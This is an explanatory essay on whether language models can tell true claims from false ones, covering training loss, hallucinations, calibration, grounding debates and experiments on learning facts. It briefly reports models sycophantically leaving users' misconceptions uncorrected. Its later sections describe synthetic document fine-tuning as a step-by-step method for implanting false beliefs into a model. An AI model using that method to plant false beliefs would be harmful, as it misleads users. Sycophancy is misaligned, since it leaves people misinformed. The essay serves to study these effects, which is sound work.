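# Can a language model tell whether what it learned is true? Factual grounding, self-correction and outdated knowledge

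## What would it mean for a language model to know that a claim is true?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. Each piece, called a token, can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. To produce a reply, the program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, calculates new probabilities, and repeats this until the reply is complete. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" becomes the most likely one to follow.

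The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the program combines with the incoming text. Everything the model has learned is stored in these numbers, and it has no separate list of sentences marked true or false.

### How the weights get their values

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token throughout a huge fixed body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right continuation at every point. Training tries to make one number small, the next-token loss:

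$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that actually comes next, $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding text, and $N$ is the number of predictions. The loss is the average of $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.693 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.605, as Raschka calculates in *Next-token prediction*.

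If the sentence "Tim Cook runs Apple." splits into five tokens, the model makes four predictions, because "Tim" serves only as input. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | Cook | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Tim Cook | runs | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| Tim Cook runs | Apple | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Tim Cook runs Apple | . | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The four values add up to 6.21, so the loss, which is their average, is about 1.55. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to more text.

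Suppose the text had contained "Tim Cook runs Samsung." and the model had given "Samsung" a probability of 0.001. With the other values unchanged, the loss would be about 3.22, and the adjustment would make "Samsung" more probable after "Tim Cook runs". The loss is higher because the model gave "Samsung" a low probability, not because the sentence is false. A true sentence about the head of an obscure firm could easily have a higher loss. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements, so the model's predictions are compared only with the text.

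### From text predictor to deployed assistant

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is awkward to talk to. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, handle the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version just continues the text, since nothing in its training marked the line as one side of a conversation. Developers teach the model to reply through post-training, which uses instructions paired with suitable answers, and rewards that often come from people's ratings of the model's replies. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argues that the result is still a text predictor, slightly skewed toward continuations that users and raters would approve of. Those continuations are often true, but the training aims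 at approval rather than truth.

Developers normally update a model's weights during training and hold them constant in service, according to *SoftModel* (2026), a paper proposing models that keep learning in use. When a user types a correction into a chat, it becomes part of the text that the model continues, but it doesn't change the weights. The correction has no effect on later chats unless the surrounding software saves it and inserts it again. Providers do update their models, in cycles of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), but not after each conversation.

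Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or search. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) isolates it by comparing two set-ups. In the first, the experimenters train a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and ask questions without showing it the facts, so anything the training contributed must come from the weights. In the second, they leave the original model's weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt with the question. Both set-ups can produce the same correct sentence, but only the trained model would still produce it without the fact in the prompt.

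### Three abilities that the word "know" runs together

A model may give true answers. It may also tell true statements from false ones, for instance by rating "Tim Cook runs Apple" as true and "Tim Cook runs Samsung" as false. And it may check a claim, which means getting evidence from the world and changing its answer if the evidence goes against it.

A model can give true answers without being able to check them. Apple (2026) announced in April that John Ternus would replace Tim Cook as chief executive on September 1. A model whose training text ends before the announcement, and which has no web access, would answer "Tim Cook" if a user asked who runs Apple on Monday, August 31. That answer would be true, but the same answer would be false on Tuesday, even though the model's weights had not changed. Monday's answer would be right because the training text was accurate and Cook was still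 chief executive. The ability to tell true from false would not help, since the model could reject the Samsung sentence every time and still classify the Cook sentence as true on Tuesday.

On a traditional philosophical analysis, a model knows that Tim Cook runs Apple only if it believes the claim, the claim is true, and the model has a justification for believing it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies this analysis to language models, focusing on belief, which it treats as a degree of confidence that should change with the evidence. The models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that carrying information about the world is not enough for belief, because a belief is a state that is correct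 only if it is true.

Shanahan is even stricter about the bare model. He says it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks Wikipedia literally knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model has no access to an external reality where it could check its words. People can look at a map, ask someone who knows the region, or go there, and they can change their minds if they turn out to be wrong. For Shanahan, this ability separates them from the model even if most of them have only read the Burundi claim somewhere and never checked it.

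That argument makes a strong case that bare weights cannot check a claim. Shanahan also concludes from it that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth at all, which seems to go too far. If the training text left enough clues, a model cut off from the world might still have internal states that differ between true and false statements. Only experiments can settle whether it does. Shanahan also limits the argument to the bare model. If a system regularly consulted a trustworthy source and corrected its predictions accordingly, he thinks talk of belief would be more compelling, though still not straightforward. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he writes that the need for caution about the word "belief" gradually lessens as developers add capabilities. On this view, checking a claim takes a whole system, including its search tools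 and the documents it receives.

### Sums, proofs and chief executives

For some claims, a model's lack of contact with the world hardly matters. If a model outputs 17 × 24 = 408, it can check the answer by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, or by dividing 408 by 24 to see whether the result is 17. It can check a proof in a similar way, by seeing whether each line follows from the earlier ones. Logic, as Shanahan puts it, is content neutral. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle is.

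A claim about who runs a company today is empirical, meaning that its truth depends on how the world is. "Tim Cook runs Apple" and "John Ternus runs Apple" are both coherent sentences. A model can work out that they cannot both be true if the company has a single chief executive, but it cannot tell which one is true by reasoning alone.

Reasoning helps with empirical claims once something else supplies the premises. A model whose training text includes Apple's April announcement that John Ternus would take over from Tim Cook, and whose input includes today's date, can infer that Ternus is now in charge. The date has to come from outside because people keep using a model after its knowledge cutoff. The inference also assumes that the plan went ahead. It did, as the Associated Press reported in *Apple's new CEO John Ternus takes over from Tim Cook*, but the board could have changed the plan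 after April, and a model could not have ruled that out by deduction from the press release.

### Four kinds of factual error

Sometimes a model learns a falsehood from its training text. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds technical but means nothing. It seems to have begun when someone digitized two papers from the 1950s and the process joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another. Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude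 3.5. These later models produced the phrase because it was in the text they were trained to predict. They are now old, so the test doesn't show whether current models still make the error.

An invented claim has no such source. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and the title of his doctoral dissertation. It gave three dates and three different titles, all wrong. There is no reason to think any document contained these answers, which resemble real ones only in form.

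An outdated answer was once true. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) asked four AI assistants questions about the news. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis when asked who the Pope was, although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them, according to the EBU's summary of *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). That figure combines outdated and invented information, so it doesn't show how common either one is.

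The same study found a case where a model misread a document it had been given. Radio France asked Gemini about the gesture that Elon Musk made at Donald Trump's inauguration, which some people took for a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that Musk had had "an erection in his right arm". The line apparently came from a comedian's satirical column, which Gemini presented as fact.

We can't always tell from an answer which kind of error produced it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania with her team and put blog posts and sham papers about it online in early 2024. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The assistants may have absorbed the disease in training or found the papers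 through live search. The short interval makes search plausible for at least some of the answers. The fix depends on which happened, because removing a web page stops a search engine from finding it but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

Researchers also disagree about what to call these errors. OpenAI uses "hallucination" for any plausible but false statement that a model generates. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. In one of their examples, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, after Paris had held the 2024 games. The answer is wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the reverse case, a document places the 2024 games on Mars,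 and the model, asked what the document says, gives the factually correct answer "Paris", which contradicts the document. The wider definition is closer to ordinary usage and more convenient for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. But Bang and colleagues are right that the cases need different standards, because faithfulness to a document can be checked against the document itself, while factual truth has to be checked against a source of right answers outside the model.

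### Confidence and "I don't know"

A model that cannot check a claim could still signal how much to trust its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence each, about 700 should be right. But a model with no information about people's birthdays could guess a date for each person with a confidence of 1 in 365, and it would be very well calibrated even though nearly all its guesses were wrong. A model can also become miscalibrated as facts change. Text from 2025 justified near-total confidence that Tim Cook was Apple's CEO, but that confidence was badly misplaced by the autumn of 2026.

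Abstention is declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it broadly enough to include refusals on grounds of harm and hedged answers such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." For factual questions, the relevant kind is abstaining for lack of knowledge. Models often guess instead, partly because the usual tests reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Answering "I don't know" would have prevented the three dissertation titles. Abstaining helps less with outdated answers, because a model that has seen the old fact thousands of times and never the new one has little in its weights to prompt doubt.

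## Does learning to predict text favour true claims?

The argument that pretraining never checks an empirical claim has three premises:

1. Pretraining changes the weights only to lower the next-token loss.
2. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model calculated and the tokens that came next in the text.
3. The truth of an empirical claim depends on the world, and people can write the same sentence whether it is true or false.

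Facts can influence a model only through what people wrote, so if the world had been different but the text the same, the same training run would have produced the same weights.

Suppose one document contains the sentence "The Arden Bridge opened in 1931" and another contains "The Arden Bridge opened in 1934". The bridge is invented, and each year counts as one token. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to 1931, and $1-p$ the probability it gives to 1934. The average loss on the two years is

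$$L(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

This average is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is about 0.693. A model that gave 1931 a probability of 0.9 would do well on the first document (0.105) and badly on the second (2.303), for an average of 1.204. The formula doesn't include the year the bridge really opened, so the result is the same whichever document is right. At $p = 0.5$ the two documents push the weights equally hard in opposite directions. If three documents out of four gave 1934, the best value of $p$ would be 0.25, even if all three had copied the same misprint.

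The premises are hard to dispute, since they mostly describe how the loss works. But training could favour true claims without checking them. Real text might also include a newspaper report of the opening ceremony, a photograph from 1932 with traffic on the bridge, and an article from 1981 about its fiftieth anniversary. These all fit an opening in 1931, not 1934. Wrong years tend to have separate causes, such as a typing error in one text and confusion with another bridge in another. If true claims are consistent with each other and errors are not, a model might learn the true claims more easily because they make the rest of the text easier to predict.

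### Counting the errors properly

Scattered errors make this hard to test. Suppose half the documents about the bridge give 1931 and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong years. A model that only copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1931 and 0.05 to each wrong year. In a test that compares 1931 with one wrong year at a time, 1931 is ten times as likely in all ten comparisons, even though the wrong years together are as likely as 1931.

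Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, therefore adds up all the possible errors. If $c$ is the probability of the correct answer and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ wrong ones, the correct answer's share is

$$s = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

For the bridge, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. When a corpus contains as many correct solutions as wrong ones, only a share above 0.5 shows that a model favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain. The frequency advantage is still useful in practice, because a model that always output its most likely answer would output 1931. This advantage disappears if the wrong documents all give 1934.

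### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics, where software can verify the answers. The main corpora each contained 5,000 problems, and every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as multiplying only the first term in the bracket, which would give 2x + 5 here. For the random slips, a program listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, about twelve per problem, and added up their probabilities.

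With random errors, the model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and 59.4% on a second corpus made with a different generator. The effect looked much larger in the one-at-a-time test, where the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons. Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million weights did not favour correct solutions on the main corpus, but on the second corpus the preference appeared from 12 million weights upward. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions they never saw in training, which lowers the correct solution's share and could hide a slight preference.

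The correct solution won between 43.5% and 48.8% of comparisons against a consistent false rule. These figures are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. In a test of the smallest models, the more frequent rule usually won even when it was false. A false rule that supplied 60% of the solutions won 72% of comparisons, and one that supplied 80% won 90%. These comparisons are fair because a single rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

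One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, did worse than the others. The correct version scored 55.6% against it in a model with 86 million weights. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it would be too strong to conclude that prediction never favours truth over a consistent error.

The larger models, with up to 3.08 billion weights, were given a different kind of error. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, and a digit visible in the problem determined which one, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table shows the correct solution's share on new problems, using only solutions of equal length. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a share of about 50%.

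| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The third row may not mean that training favoured falsehood. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still held 65.1% against the particular wrong answer that the pattern selected. The models may have shifted towards the false pattern, or they may just have become less sure of the arithmetic, and the saved results cannot distinguish between the two. The experiment does show that the advantage of the truth depends on how unpredictable the errors are.

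Krestnikov originally had a more ambitious explanation, based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Correct solutions follow compact rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a model under pressure to compress might favour the correct ones. Two experiments seemed to confirm this:

- **More false rules.** Going from one false rule to two, assigned to problems at random, raised the correct solution's success in one-at-a-time comparisons from 47% to 79%. Its share of the total probability went from 47.9% to 47.8%.
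- **A longer false rule.** Krestnikov increased the number of constants that a single false rule had to store from 1 to 64. The correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but against all possible errors it fell to 51.3%.

In both cases the models had spread their probability over more wrong answers, as in the example with ten wrong years. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the experiments were evidence for the mechanism. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but nobody has measured it here.

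Krestnikov's experiment with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs is closer to a test of empirical claims. One version replaced names at random, and another replaced them consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text. With consistent replacement, they favoured the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. With random replacement, they favoured it in about 70%. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure, because there are so many possible wrong paragraphs that a model copying frequencies would favour the original in nearly every comparison.

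Consistent replacement is an extreme case, because the false claims fit together almost as well as the real facts. Most real falsehoods contradict some other fact. For example, a bridge that opened in 1934 cannot have carried traffic in 1932. In a suggestive result from Krestnikov, adding steps that checked the false-rule answers against other kinds of calculation raised the correct solution's success rate from 47% to 71% in the smallest models, and from 51% to 61% at 86 million weights. But these were one-at-a-time comparisons, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

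The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Prediction can favour truth when errors are scattered, and perhaps when they conflict with other text, but the measured advantage is modest, and the models were far smaller than those in commercial use. Mathematics is also a favourable case because its right answers follow from rules. No rule gives the year a bridge opened, so a nine-point advantage in algebra gives little reason to expect the same for isolated dates. Prediction is even less likely to favour truth when many documents consistently repeat the same false claim, whether by accident or because someone planted it.

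### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Popular misconceptions are consistent errors of this kind. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is highly likely given the model's training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis.

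The best model Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Replies such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so these figures don't estimate how often it was wrong in general.

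Within a family of models, the larger ones generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, so confusing wording was probably not the main cause. They concluded that the larger models had learned the superstitions better.

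That trend did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that it did much better after post-training. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the test's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human performance. By then even base models seemed to improve with size, but they still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training contributed much of the gain.

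Part of the reason base models improve, even though pretraining has no check on the facts, may be that people have published refutations as well as myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs* (2025) makes this point about popular myths in psychology, which models are likely to encounter both asserted and refuted. A model that predicts text more accurately can learn which contexts lead to superstitions and which lead to corrections. But the TruthfulQA questions have also been public since 2021, and the benchmark's team acknowledges that developers may have targeted them during post-training.

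The scores also need some caution, because a model could score well above chance on the 2025 version without knowing any of the facts. That version asks models to choose between a true and a false answer, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the two often differ in style. Their classifier used six features, including the number of negations and the length of the answer, and told true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. On the project page, they report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

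A model that recognises a myth in a test may still not correct it in conversation. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025) found that models were better than people at spotting false statements about the brain, but often failed to point out the same misconceptions when they appeared in a user's question. The models did so more often when explicitly asked to correct unsupported assumptions.

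### Learning about the world from other people's words

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that text can connect a model to the world. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and then tries to impersonate one of the two people. Bender and Koller argue that because the octopus has never observed either island, it has learned only the form of the language, and its replies have no connection to the things the two people discuss. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds that the octopus cannot deal adequately with new events outside what it has learned from the messages.

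Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone may have heard of the mathematician Peano only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, but the person is still talking about Peano, because they picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to him. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes further, arguing that a being with no senses could still have thoughts that are true or false.

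Critics answer that a speaker must not only hear a name but also intend to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this theory of names, set this condition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes a similar condition in Hilary Putnam's work and says it remains controversial whether models can have such intentions.

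Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument doesn't show that a model can tell true claims from false ones. In their example, the name refers to Peano even though the sentence about him is false. A model that outputs "The Arden Bridge opened in 1934" could likewise refer to the bridge but get the year wrong. Reynolds argues that having meaningful words and being able to detect and repair a new error are separate achievements.

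The comparison with people is a stronger objection to the claim that text gives no contact with fact. Almost everyone who knows when an old bridge opened has read the date or heard it from someone. If a reporter attended the ceremony in 1931 and wrote down the date, and the report later entered a training corpus, the event influenced the model's weights. It would be odd to accept that chain as a source of knowledge for a newspaper reader but reject it for a model simply because it consists of text. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as reliable transmitters of knowledge that people have evaluated, though the models lack access to the reasons that make it well founded. Models also reproduce the errors people supply.

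But a person who learns from testimony can also check it by observation, as Shanahan points out. If a guidebook puts the railway station in the wrong street, a reader who goes there has reason to doubt the book's dates as well. People also discover mistakes by acting on them. Someone who plans a centenary party for 2034 based on a wrong date will probably be corrected by the local historical society.

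Another is memory of who said what, and when. A reader who remembers getting the date 1934 from a particular guidebook can drop it on learning that the book is unreliable, and can reconsider everything else that came from the book. Pretraining doesn't record which documents made the model more likely to predict 1934. If the publisher prints a correction, the model learns to predict it like any other text, and may even train on it before the original mistake, because training doesn't have to follow the order of publication.

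This difference is one of degree. People often forget where they learned something, and a model can learn to associate a claim with its source because many documents name their sources and dates. It may also learn to give some kinds of source more weight. But a model in pretraining can't go back to a doubtful source, question its author or look for another witness, as a person can, because it doesn't choose what text it gets next.

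Reynolds distinguishes two ways facts can constrain a model's output. Training can preserve the effects of people's earlier corrections, which might even leave differences inside the model between true and false statements. Correcting a new error, however, requires a route by which current evidence can reach the output. A laboratory that uses a calibrated instrument to report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has such a route, because its report would probably have been different if the sample had contained a different amount. A model working from text alone could produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, whatever the sample contained.

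Corrections in the training text may be enough for a model to learn the year a famous bridge opened, because the date never changes and historians have had decades to argue about it in print. But they cannot help the model identify a chief executive who takes over unexpectedly after training ends.

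## What happens when a model is trained on a new claim, true or false?

To make a model name an unexpected new chief executive, a developer can train it further on text about the appointment. This works the same way if the appointment never happened, because further training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained two copies of each of eight models, one on true statements about capital cities and one on false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country and everything else matched. The copies trained on falsehoods gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. In a separate experiment on one model, further training on true statements brought the share of comparisons favouring the true capital back to between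 96.4% and 100%.

Direct questions are an easy test, though. Tian and Rizoiu also tested the models with a guessing game that uses eight city cards. Without seeing the cards, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led to the false card in only 2.8% of games, against 1.1% for the copy trained on true statements. Across the eight models, false choices rose by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model can give a new answer to a direct question while the claim has little effect on anything else.

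### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to make a claim spread further. Developers train the model on thousands of generated documents that all treat the claim as true, instead of repeating one sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false claims, including one that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (it is about 350°F). Their procedure has four steps:

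1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), propose specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them.
3. Put a short fixed tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
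4. Train an existing assistant to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining, but leave the tag out of the loss.

For each claim, the researchers spent about $80 to generate about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant from Meta, by adding a small set of weights and adjusting only those, leaving the original weights unchanged.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested 24 false claims of four kinds. The last column of the table gives the result of a strict test of the model's internal states, explained below.

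| Kind of claim | Example | Could the strict test tell it from true claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

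Some tests checked whether a model used a claim in related tasks without being asked about it directly. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the claim or the truth, and the scores leave out ambiguous answers. SDF models used the implanted claims at high rates, except for the egregious ones. One trained on the false law of gravity even used it when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

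Asserting the claim in a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, worked about as well on these tasks, but the two methods differed when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the invented background.

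Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model from 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. For the strict test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one smaller model, using the same pipeline, and looked for any direction in the activations that separated the false claims from the true ones. This probe identified most of the false claims, but none of those about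 events after the cutoff.

That separation doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may partly have detected words expressing surprise, which were far more common in the synthetic documents than in web text. The results for events after the cutoff are also less impressive than they look, because the model often favoured the false version before this training. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was that these events hadn't happened.

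### What a model resists

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) tends to work better when the model already finds the false claim plausible. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

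Models also resisted egregious claims inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Models usually began to adopt implanted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though egregious claims needed more. For more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as generating new ones. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%.

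Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's statements followed fixed templates, which may partly explain why the false capitals hardly affected the guessing game.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to their belief in the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked directly.

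One change did prevent the claims from taking hold. The researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents, with a system prompt that labelled the information as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model answered truthfully. They think training strengthened role-play without changing the model's ordinary answers. That explanation fits the result, but they didn't test it directly.

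A model therefore resists a claim mainly when what it has already learned makes the claim improbable. This helps against the inverse cube law, but it would work equally well against a true discovery that contradicted the textbooks. It gives almost no protection against a false name for a new chief executive, which could be as plausible as the real one.

### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source of a claim matters by revising their finished documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all signs of authority. These changes made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the scores on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

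The content of the documents mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the invented background, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Fixing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly both improved the results substantially, while making the documents look more realistic had little effect.

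*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found that models can learn to absorb more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

The first stage contained definitions, each linking a string to a person, and separate questions and answers about the strings. Every definition began with one of two random tags, which represented two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if a definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers, so "abc" might be defined as Socrates while the answers put "abc" in the United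 Kingdom.

The second stage contained only definitions of new strings, with no questions, so treating the tags differently had no benefit during that stage. Yet when the researchers asked about the new strings, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It disappeared if the tag had not predicted agreement in the first stage.

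When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. On that test, it may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't fully explain the effect, but they found one clue. After the first stage, training updates from a reliably tagged definition pointed in more nearly the same direction as updates from the matching answers, so learning one would help with the other.

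The two studies probably got different results because their training data differed in how well the source predicted a text's usefulness. Pythia saw many examples in which the tag predicted whether a definition would help with other text. Nothing in the SDF corpora showed that documents naming a famous university were more useful than those naming an invented one. A model could have learned to favor respected sources in pretraining, but real documents from respected and obscure sources mostly agree on ordinary facts, so the signal would be much weaker.

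The amount of text also differed. Each new string had a definition, while an SDF model saw 40,000 documents supporting the same claim. That much repetition could easily hide a small effect of credibility, especially on direct questions, where scores were already near their ceiling. Slocum and colleagues also compared impressive sources with unknown ones, not with sources whose claims had repeatedly proved wrong. A fairer comparison would first train a model on many false claims from one named outlet and true claims from another, then attribute the same implanted claim to each.

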